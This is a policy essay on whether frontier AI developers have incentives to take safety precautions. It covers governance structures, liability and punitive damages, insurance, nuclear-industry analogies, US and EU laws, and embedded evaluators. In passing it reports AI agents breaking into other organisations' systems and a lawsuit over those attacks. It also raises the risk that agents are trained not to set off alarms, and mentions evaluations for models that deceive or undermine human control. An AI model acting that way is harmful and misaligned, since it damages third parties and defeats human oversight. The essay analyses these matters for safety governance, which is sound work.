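OpenAI's conditions limit this, but keeping stronger safeguards than a rival that has almost none isn't difficult. The limit on overall risk therefore matters more, and OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met that limit. If five developers each add two percentage points to the yearly chance of a disaster, each can call its own contribution small, although together they add about ten points.

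### Does a careful leader pull the others up?

Anthropic hoped its policy would start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to have better safeguards. Other companies did follow, at least on paper. OpenAI published a similar framework within three months and Google DeepMind within eight. By early 2026, Williams and Freund counted eleven companies that had followed Anthropic, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had drawn on these frameworks.

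Companies had reasons besides Anthropic's example to publish safety frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish them. Some might have done so even if no competitor had gone first.

It is harder to show that practice followed. Anthropic says that some companies have introduced classifiers against biological weapons that resemble its own, but it doesn't name them. OpenAI switched on its stronger biology safeguards two months after Anthropic did, which fits the theory. But OpenAI's own tests had also given it a reason to, so it might have acted then anyway. Both companies had adopted frameworks more than two years before their agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026.

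A careful leader has the best chance of raising its rivals' safety standards when it makes a safeguard cheaper. Anthropic made its classifiers much cheaper to run and published its methods. A rival that copies those methods gives up much less than Anthropic did at first. In the two-company example, this makes skipping the safeguard less attractive.

The theory works less well for safeguards that drive customers away. OpenAI didn't copy Anthropic's 30-day data retention rule, and Anthropic later softened it.

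In its policy, Anthropic also promises a significant effort to match a rival's safeguard if it is clearly better, provided that this would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the rival. It doesn't promise to delay a model until it has matched the safeguard.

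## Do owners and investors protect precaution or wear it down?

Rivals push a frontier developer to hurry, and its owners may too. Shareholders usually elect a company's directors, the directors appoint the chief executive, and investors supply much of the money for computing. Anthropic and OpenAI have adopted unusual structures that make it harder for shareholders to overrule a decision to put safety first.

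### What a public benefit corporation changes

Both companies are public benefit corporations, a type of US company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

Public benefit corporation status protects directors who turn down money. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than advisers thought the company was worth that the directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could also have weighed the effect on the public. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its board can hold back a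 profitable model without breaching its duty to shareholders.

But the legal form doesn't require the board to hold the model back. Delaware law, which governs both companies, accepts whatever balance directors strike if they are informed and have no conflict of interest, unless no sensible person would approve it. Only shareholders can sue the directors for striking a bad balance, so someone harmed by a model can't. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue need shares worth $2 million or 2% of the total, whichever is less. At Anthropic's listing price of $83, about 24,000 shares would be enough, so a safety campaigner with rich backers could bring a case, though winning it would be much harder.

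Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* concedes that the public benefit corporation form legally allows directors to consider the public but doesn't make them accountable to it. Other listed public benefit corporations offer little guidance. Two of them, Warby Parker and Lemonade, sell glasses and insurance, which couldn't cause a catastrophe.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's answer was the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a single share that pays nothing but lets it elect and remove directors who, according to Anthropic's prospectus, make up a majority of the board.

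That majority is less secure than it sounds, because the trust elects only three of the board's seven directors on its own. Ordinary shareholders elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but can't appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which Boston 25 News says the founders will probably control. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who is a founder and the chief executive's sister, is on that committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

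The founders also control the ordinary shareholders' three seats. Through a company called Founder LLC, they hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Financial Express reports that each of the seven founders, including Dario Amodei, has one vote inside Founder LLC, so any four of them can decide how to cast the whole 50.1%.

The table shows who could change a decision about delaying a model, assuming a full board that decides by simple majority.

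| Who | Could they end a delay that managers want? | Could they impose a delay that managers oppose? |
|---|---|---|
| Public shareholders | No, they have at most 49.9% of ordinary votes | No |
| The trust | Only if a fourth director joins its three | Only if a fourth director joins its three |
| Four of the seven founders | Only through the board, where they choose three directors | Only through the board |
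| Any four directors | Yes | Yes |

Public investors therefore can't make Anthropic release a model that its founders want to delay. But the same arrangement protects the founders from the trust. If managers wanted to release a model that the trust thought unsafe, the trust could replace its own three directors with firmer ones and still lose the vote four to three. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust also can't dismiss the chief executive directly.

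Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also requires the trust to approve some Risk Reports, but the company can rewrite that policy.

The trust could also lose an open dispute with the founders. In thezvi, Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees vote on this kind of question through special shares, which they hold almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity.

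The trust has been slow to gain its full power, and its trustees may not be best placed to judge a dangerous model. Kingston, a business ethics professor who follows the trust, notes that Anthropic first announced a trust-appointed majority in April 2026, and that a departure in May left the board split three to three. By August the trust had only three members: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health; Richard Fontaine, a foreign policy specialist; and Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank. Kingston thought they covered foreign policy and economic disruption well, but not the danger of losing control of AI. The board's safety and risk committee, made up of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, has a similar profile.

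The trustees are capable and can hire experts, but a trustee who can't judge a technical argument for safety has to rely on the company's staff or outside evaluators. Managers strongly influence what both groups see.

### The founders' own money

The founders hold most of the power, so their incentives matter more than the trustees'. The prospectus lists 241 million to 245 million shares for each founder, including some stock options and share awards. At the first-day closing price of about $97, each holding was worth around $24 billion. A delay that lowered the share price by 5% would cost each founder about $1.2 billion on paper.

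The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, so their own share of that loss is about $240 million. The promise weakens their personal motive to rush, but it may also give them a new motive, because a founder who plans to spend the money on good causes can see a higher share price as a public benefit.

Investors without votes can also put pressure on Anthropic because it needs money. Its cash and short-term investments in June, plus all $81.3 billion from its listing, would cover less than a quarter of its spending commitments. Revenue will have to cover most of the rest, and the company may need to borrow or sell more shares. If a long delay makes investors sell and the share price falls, new shares will raise less money and the share awards that keep staff at the company will lose value.

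For now, Anthropic's protection from investors depends on seven founders who get on well. Once most of them have left, their special share will disappear. The Standard reports that the board will then divide into three groups serving three-year terms, so outsiders could not replace all the elected directors in a single year.

### When a board tries to use its power

OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 but could not keep him out, despite their legal power over the company. A non-profit then controlled OpenAI, and its directors had no duty to make money for shareholders. They said they had lost confidence in Altman, and reportedly acted partly because of safety concerns.

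TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* describes the pressure that then came from Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, and from venture capitalists and staff who owned valuable equity. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. OpenAI reinstated Altman after five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The investors got this result without a vote because the company was worth little without its staff.

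*Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports on a paper by the Harvard legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter comparing OpenAI with Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the licence of the Israeli company that sold the ice cream. After boycotts and lawsuits, Unilever overrode them and gave the licensee permanent rights. Fried and Reiter argue that the boards of both companies harmed investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted.

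Fried therefore liked that, before Anthropic's listing, a large majority of investors could end the trust. He expected the threat of removal to make trustees back off when investors strongly objected. That may keep a trust from wrecking a company over a small matter. But it would also make the trust weakest when a delay was most expensive, and a very dangerous model may also be very profitable.

Both cases are imperfect tests of precaution. Ben & Jerry's directors were fighting over politics, and OpenAI's board never explained its reasons in enough detail to persuade the staff. A board that presented test results showing that a model had helped a novice grow a virus might have kept more of the staff's support.

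### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director, and its Safety and Security Committee can veto decisions on safety grounds. The attorneys general of California and Delaware also obtained a stricter rule than Anthropic's. On safety and security questions, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits.

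On paper, a decision to delay a model has more protection at OpenAI than at Anthropic. But Fried says that almost every Foundation director also sits on the board of the company the Foundation is meant to oversee, and that Altman selected the current board. He also thinks OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to loosen the terms if its structure puts off buyers when it lists its shares. The veto is weak protection against investors if the company can renegotiate it when it needs money.

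Google DeepMind has no comparable guardian. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with its other main AI laboratory in 2023. The combined unit is part of Alphabet, an ordinary company. DeepMind spent years negotiating for more independence, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks without granting it. Google DeepMind's leaders can recommend a delay, but Alphabet's chief executive and board can overrule them.

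Outside investors have little power at Alphabet either. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Courts also give the boards of ordinary companies wide freedom to make business decisions, so Alphabet could delay a model and defend the delay by arguing that an accident would damage the company.

Alphabet's main advantage is its profit of more than $100 billion a year, mostly from advertising. It could afford a delay that would strain a company that depends on income from its newest model. But chatbots threaten Alphabet's search business, which gives it a reason to hurry.

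### OpenAI's promise of 20%

A board can stop a release, but most safety work depends on smaller decisions about staff and computing power. OpenAI's best-known promise about those decisions failed within a year.

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to the work over the four years.

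People could easily read this as a fifth of all the computing OpenAI would ever have. Suppose the company used 100 units of computing in the first year and tripled its use every year. It would use 4,000 units over four years, and a fifth of that is 800. A fifth of the first year's amount, given every year, adds up to only 80 units, or 2% of the total. OpenAI could also have kept to its wording by giving the team very little at first and most of its share in the fourth year.

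By most accounts, the team didn't get even the smaller amount. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that its computing never came close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more. The sources were anonymous and OpenAI published no figures, so outsiders can't tell how large the shortfall was. When Leike resigned that month, he also said publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for computing and that its research had become harder to do.

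Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI dissolved the team. It moved the work into its other research groups under John Schulman, a co-founder, who left for Anthropic in August. At the end of May the board created the Safety and Security Committee, with Altman among its first members. Altman left the committee in September, when OpenAI made it an independent body that could delay a release.

OpenAI replaced a promised research budget with a committee that has the power to stop unsafe models. That power is useful, but it doesn't provide the methods needed to make those models safe.

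OpenAI made the promise when its non-profit's directors had no duty to make a profit, so investors alone don't explain the failure. Managers, not those directors, decided each week which team got the computers, and any computer time they gave to long-term research couldn't be used to train or sell a product. A promise of this kind needs at least a stated total, a yearly schedule and published accounts, and OpenAI's had none of them.

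### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety could cost them money. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, its leaders might put the mission ahead of the company's financial interests, even in the long term, which could lower the value of the shares. NDTV Profit adds that the company might delay or abandon opportunities in order to pursue its public purpose, even at shareholders' expense in the near term. The prospectus also disclosed a delay of more than a month to pre-training, which Anthropic could cite as an example.

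Some people see these warnings as candour. Risk factors fill 93 pages of the filing, compared with 38 in SpaceX's filing from earlier in the year. Brad Gerstner of Altimeter Capital, an investor in Anthropic, was unworried by the public alarm in September and wrote that the market "knows how to price risk", Hindustan Times reports.

Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks before going public. John Coffee, a securities law expert at Columbia, told Hindustan Times that disclosing the dangers in advance has a practical purpose, which is to limit Anthropic's liability for securities fraud. Disclosure wouldn't give it the same protection against claims from people injured by its products.

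The warnings in Anthropic's filing give its board legal protection whether it holds back a model or releases one too early. This can help a careful company, because an investor who loses money when Anthropic holds back a model will find it hard to complain of being misled. But Anthropic also warns that its models could cause catastrophic harm, so an investor who loses money because it released a model too early faces the same difficulty.

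The text supports critics who see a promise that binds no one, because the company said that it *may* give up profit for safety and named no circumstances in which it must. Experts quoted by Boston 25 News thought the structure left Anthropic wide freedom to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said the real test would come when the public benefit became costly. Mowshowitz argues in thezvi that the filing also played down the danger to make Anthropic look like a normal company.

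Amodei was firmer on the day of the listing. ABC News' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) quotes his pledge to pace training and release, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that the systems are safe and under human control. He told CNBC that a developer that used to drive at 60 miles an hour could now drive at 200, because AI helps to build AI, and that Anthropic might choose 90, which would still be 50% faster than before.

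Shareholders would struggle to enforce that pledge. An investor generally has to show a loss to win damages over a false statement, but a company that broke the pledge by releasing a model early might well see its share price rise.

### What the listing shows about investors

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 in November 2026, above its proposed range of $70 to $78. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion. The shares closed 17% higher on their first day of trading, 19 November, which valued the company at $1.75 trillion.

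Investors had read 93 pages of risks and still wanted more shares than they could get at $83. That demand doesn't show that they approved of Anthropic putting safety first, because a share price reflects everything investors expect from a company, and Anthropic's revenue had grown by 45% in a single quarter. Suppose they thought the company would be worth $1.9 trillion without its safety commitments and $1.75 trillion with them. The listing would have been just as successful, even though investors believed precaution had lowered the company's value by $150 billion.

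They may also have expected the commitments to cost very little. Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei called on 12 September for the industry to slow down.

The first-day rise is even weaker evidence. Banks usually price new shares a little low so that they sell, and US listings since 1980 have risen by nearly a fifth on average on their first day, according to Ritter's data. The price also fell short of earlier hopes. In September Anthropic wanted a valuation of $2 trillion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Trevor Noren, an investment analyst, told the paper that investors were more immediately concerned about whether misbehaving models would stop the company from growing. Axios had suggested in June that some investors might discount the stock because Anthropic is a public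 benefit corporation, but nobody can tell from the final price whether they did.

Investors' reaction to an unexpected delay would be better evidence. By the earlier estimate, a one-month delay costs Anthropic $1 billion to $2 billion in revenue in a quarter, or about 0.1% of its market value. If Anthropic announced such a delay and its shares fell 2% more than those of similar companies, that extra fall would cut its market value by $35 billion, far more than the lost sales. Investors would be punishing precaution, or at least the loss of a lead. If the share price held steady or rose, they might think the delay worthwhile.

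A single case could still mislead, because investors also learn from a delay that a model is late or hard to control. Researchers would need to study several delays at several companies and separate those that mainly protected the public from those that protected the company's secrets. Investors already react measurably to other news. After Anthropic reported its slower third quarter, its implied value fell by about 4% on prediction markets, where people bet on future events.

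### OpenAI's decision to wait

OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026. On 12 September Altman told Fortune that it would not list that year. "Given everything happening with safety," he said, it was "an ill-advised moment to go public". The break-in at Hugging Face had happened only two months earlier, in July, and OpenAI paused most of the work on its strongest models later in September.

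The reason is plausible, because a listed company has to report results every quarter and a long pause soon after listing would anger investors who had just bought the shares. A board that expects to pause work again has good reason to stay private.

But Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI had already indicated it was unlikely to be ready to list before 2027. If so, Altman gave a safety reason for a delay that would have happened anyway. The newspaper also took his remark partly as a dig at Anthropic. In June, Fried had suggested that OpenAI's structure might make it hard to list at a good price. Prospective shareholders would also have wanted to assess the lawsuits OpenAI faced over deaths linked to ChatGPT. These explanations are all compatible with Altman's, and no public document shows how much weight the company gave to each.

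Staying private also has a drawback for safety, because outsiders learn less. Gadinis thinks the questions investors ask a listed company could do as much for accountability as the rest of Anthropic's structure. The public learned of Anthropic's training delay from its prospectus, and OpenAI has published nothing similar about its own spending or risks.

Postponing a listing doesn't delay a model's release either. OpenAI had begun releasing Astra, its first model at the Critical level for cyber security, nine days before Altman spoke.

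## What could make precaution the profitable or required choice?

A penalty can change what a company does even if nobody ever pays it. In the example of the two rival companies, suppose any company that skips its safeguards must pay a penalty of 5.

| | B takes time | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes time** | 10, 10 | 4, 9 |
| **A skips** | 9, 4 | 3, 3 |

If B takes time, A now earns 10 by taking time and 9 by skipping. If B skips, A earns 4 by taking time and 3 by skipping. A does better by taking time in both cases, and so does B. When both take time, each earns 10, compared with 8 when both raced, and neither pays the penalty. Two selfish companies could therefore both want this rule, as long as it applied to both.

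Any penalty above 4 is enough if it is certain. If a company thinks it has a one in two chance of paying, the penalty must be above 8, and at one in ten it must be above 40. Courts, insurers, legislators and the companies themselves could impose penalties, but most penalties that exist in late 2026 are too small or too unlikely.

### Charging for near misses

In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), Weil, a law professor at Touro University, finds two weaknesses in US liability law. He thinks that victims will struggle to prove negligence and that courts have too little freedom to award punitive damages, which they add to a victim's compensation to deter bad conduct.

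To prove negligence, a victim has to identify a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken. Weil would apply strict liability instead. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, he compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping wild animals. Strict liability gives up the extra incentive that Shavell found in negligence, but that incentive exists only if courts can recognise proper care.

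Strict liability alone fails when a disaster would bankrupt the company. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes charging companies for such disasters in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the aim is to make the amount developers expect to pay about equal to the harm they expect to cause.

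The company worth $1.5 trillion, with a 0.2% yearly chance of causing a $20 trillion catastrophe, could never pay $18.5 trillion of the damage. That unpaid damage averages $37 billion a year. If the company also had a smaller accident of the same kind every two years, a court would have to add $74 billion in punitive damages to each one to recover that amount.

If the $5 billion safeguard halved the chance of both kinds of accident, the company would save $18.5 billion a year in punitive damages, on top of the $1.5 billion it gained from protecting its own value. The total of $20 billion equals the public's gain and exceeds the safeguard's cost, so the company would buy it.

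A court would struggle to set the amount of punitive damages. If a jury put the chance of catastrophe at 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the award would fall from $74 billion to $7.4 billion. The Supreme Court has also held that the Constitution seldom allows punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation. If the smaller accident did $1 billion of damage, a $74 billion award would be far over that limit, which a state legislature can't remove.

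A company might also prevent the small accidents without making the large one less likely, for example by training its agents not to set off alarms. In the discussion under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledges this danger and says he would make the award depend heavily on how much preventing the small accident also reduces the larger risk. Someone would have to measure that reduction, and the developer would have most of the data.

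In a post for LawAI, a legal research institute, Weil admits two other limits: punitive damages can't work if a catastrophe comes without smaller accidents first, and courts couldn't fairly make a company pay for hurrying its rivals. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung argue that liability should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability deals directly with the main problem, that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them. He is right about the problem, but a lawsuit comes after the harm, and so far no US court has applied his formula to AI.

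### California's case against OpenAI

California is testing whether existing law can require precaution. On 16 November 2026 it sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the suit as the first by a state over AI cyberattacks. The state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of misleading consumers about the safety of its tests. It wants a court to order OpenAI to develop and test its models safely, and to pay for its violations.

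According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the attorney general called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment. This is close to a negligence argument, but the state can avoid the hardest question in negligence, how to make a model safe, if it can show that OpenAI failed to contain one.

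The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) notes that no court has tested the lawsuit's claims. OpenAI responded that every major AI developer has had this problem. It said it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards.

California's unfair competition law allows fines of up to $2,500 per violation, so the most OpenAI could owe depends on how a court counts violations. The state says there were at least 80 incidents, and 80 violations would bring a maximum fine of $200,000. If the court instead counted each misled customer, and there were a million, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. A court order controlling how OpenAI tests its models might matter more than either fine.

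The state also says that OpenAI admitted to the 80 incidents. If companies learn that admissions lead to lawsuits, they may search their records less thoroughly. To address this, the EU's Code of Practice does not treat a report of a serious incident as an admission of wrongdoing (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). Such rules work best if companies fare worse by hiding an incident than by reporting it.

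### What insurers will cover

An insurer could charge a developer less for having good safeguards. Weil wants the law to require liability insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. A developer could then go ahead only if it persuaded an insurer that its safeguards worked.

Insurers, however, have been moving away from covering AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. Two months earlier, the Financial Times had reported that several large insurers were asking regulators for permission to exclude AI more broadly. Some specialist insurers still sell AI cover, mostly to businesses worried about faulty chatbots or agents.

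The newspaper also reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was insured for up to $300 million against new AI risks. That would pay for some lawsuits but would cover only 0.0015% of the damage in the $20 trillion example. Anthropic has warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe, which suggests that compulsory insurance would either have a low limit or stop development altogether.

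An insurance exclusion usefully makes a company pay for its own accidents, but it also leaves insurers no reason to inspect the company's safeguards.

### The nuclear operators' institute

The US nuclear power industry set up private inspections after an accident that threatened all of its companies. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misread what was happening, and part of the reactor core melted. The same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, but the lesson hadn't reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

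By the end of the year the industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that runs a US nuclear power plant belongs to it. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies' plants inspects each plant and rates it from 1 to 5. INPO keeps the ratings from the public but shares them with the industry's chief executives, who don't want their own plants to rank last. The companies also own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which bases its premiums partly on the ratings.

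Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. The federal Price-Anderson Act also ties the operators together financially. If an accident costs more than the plant's $500 million of private insurance, every operator has to contribute up to about $158 million for each of its reactors. That makes about $16 billion available. The law caps the operators' liability at that point, so it doesn't solve the problem of very large disasters.

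INPO also needed the backing of a government regulator. During the 1980s it repeatedly criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent the owner's directors a scathing letter, and the company's top executives left.

US nuclear plants produced less than 60% of their possible output around 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but federal rules also became stricter and owners earned more from plants that ran reliably. Even so, in 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid, which neither INPO nor the regulator had noticed.

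| What helped INPO | Do frontier AI developers have it? |
|---|---|
| An accident at one company hurts the others | Partly, since the industry can lose public trust, but rivals may gain customers |
| Members mostly didn't compete for customers | No |
| Every operator belonged | No, developers in other countries and makers of open models could stay outside |
| A regulator could shut a plant | Only in part, since the US has no licensing system for AI models |
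| A shared insurer charged more for poor ratings | No |
| Members agreed on good practice | Only in a few areas |

Competition is the biggest difference. In 1979 most electricity companies were local monopolies, so an engineer from one could inspect another without learning anything that would help win its customers. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic's training systems would learn valuable secrets. Independent evaluators could do the inspections instead, but they would know less about daily work at a frontier developer.

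AI companies could copy the shared fund more easily. If six of them each promised $20 billion towards the damage from an accident at any one of them, the $120 billion would cover most accidents short of a catastrophe. Each company would also have a reason to complain if another was careless. But the fund would pay for only 0.6% of the damage in the $20 trillion example.

### What the law requires, and what it costs to break it

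California, New York and the EU all require frontier developers to write down how they will handle severe risks. The table gives the main terms, and Zhang and colleagues describe the duties and reporting deadlines.

| Law | Main duty | Deadline for urgent reports | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework | 24 hours, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
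| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Publish and follow a safety framework | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, with duties since August 2025 and fines since August 2026 | Assess and reduce severe risks | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, under the Code of Practice | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

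The EU's code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign it must show in some other way that it meets the AI Act's binding duties.

A $1 million fine equals what Anthropic earned in eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. By the earlier estimate, a month's delay would cost Anthropic $1 billion to $2 billion in a quarter. The fine would not stop a company that could avoid that delay by breaking California's law once.

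The European fine is closer to the size needed to deter a company. Three per cent of $35 billion, Anthropic's revenue over twelve months, is about $1 billion. A company that was certain to pay that would gain little by skipping a month of safety work, at least by the lower estimate of what the delay costs. If it thought it had an even chance of escaping the fine, the expected fine would be only about $500 million. The law also bases the fine on the previous financial year, so for a fast-growing company it would be a smaller share of current revenue.

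The European Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the EU market, much as the US government suspended Fable 5. If a fifth of Anthropic's revenue came from the EU, losing that fifth would cost the company about $1.1 billion a month at the third-quarter rate.

Under SB 53, developers write their own frameworks, so a company that makes precise promises takes more legal risk than one that makes vague ones. Legislators could fix this by setting minimum safeguards, but they would then have to decide what those should be.

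### Bills in Congress

Congress had passed no general law on frontier AI safety by early December 2026, but one became more likely after the midterm elections, although President Trump can still veto it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both houses. In an exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote.

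The most developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican, Jay Obernolte, and a Democrat, Lori Trahan, introduced in July. It would require independent audits, regular safety assessments and incident reports. The commerce secretary could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Such an order would cost a developer far more than a $1 million fine, and it could be issued before any harm occurred. But the secretary may struggle to use this power in time, because the risk must be "imminent" and a safeguard can take a year to build.

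The original bill would have stopped states from adding their own duties on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure. On 19 November Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum, so that stricter state laws would still apply, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues say she also wants new duties for developers that use AI to build AI, and that Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes.

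Two other bills would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the agents' developers and operators. Another, by Ted Lieu, would require companies to be able to shut their AI systems down. A bill by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar goes furthest, pausing advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists.

States have had mixed results in passing AI laws. Connecticut passed a broad one in 2026 despite industry opposition. A Utah bill that resembled California's law died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The Republican who wrote the bill has since won a seat in that senate. He plans to reintroduce it, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

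### Agreeing to slow down

Companies could also agree to slow down. In September 2026 Amodei called for US regulation of frontier models and, until it arrives, voluntary cooperation between developers. He also wanted an international system that included China, Hindustan Times reports. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, supported his call for a slower pace. Trump replied that beating China mattered most. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, said that if Anthropic and OpenAI believed in slowing down, they should do it.

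Sacks overlooks the case in the two-company example where A slows down alone and earns 4. But Hindustan Times argues that slower progress would hardly hurt Anthropic, because its models are already good enough for most business customers. A pause might even help Anthropic if it also held back the makers of cheaper open models. The claim that current models are good enough is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's sales, most of which come from models less than six months old. If every developer stopped together, though, customers would have no newer model to move to.

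An agreement between competitors to delay their products for safety reasons could break US competition law. To customers, it might look like a cartel that limits supply. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a society of engineers' defence that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

Amodei therefore asked for a legal waiver. The Justice Department can tell companies that it doesn't intend to sue, but customers and rivals could still sue for three times their losses. Congress could remove the risk with an exemption. Companies face less risk if they agree on how to test models rather than on when to release them, and almost none if a government orders the delay.

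### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. Each company promised internal controls on its models and an internal team to check them. An outside auditor or evaluator will then examine the controls, and an independent committee of the board will review the results.

Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord has no penalties and no agency to supervise it. The accord also doesn't set out what an auditor must test. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her company sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules about who may do them, but the question is fair because a developer can keep its promise by hiring a lenient auditor.

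The companies have since accepted deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December they agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the year. They also promised minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee meet by then. The public can at least check whether they hire the auditor on time.

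The accord doesn't commit anyone to slow down. In the two-company example, it adds no penalty, but it could make a broken promise easier to notice. Existing law may then supply the penalty, since a company that advertises an audit it never had could be guilty of deception. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes a Federal Trade Commission investigation of several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices, and a White House task force studying how to apply current liability law to them.

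### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator working inside a company could tell customers whether the company is careful and tell rivals whether it has really stopped, if the company lets the evaluator investigate and publish the findings.

METR has the best access so far. Six of its staff have office space and equipment at Anthropic, and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally protected information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can remove narrowly defined details, and METR can publicly object to a removal. Days earlier, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish.

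Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. SecureBio, which specialises in biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the developer they assess. But Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own evaluators, so an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient.

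Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer of employee-like access. The arrangements OpenAI announced in November are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine human control. Transluce will spend six weeks on OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

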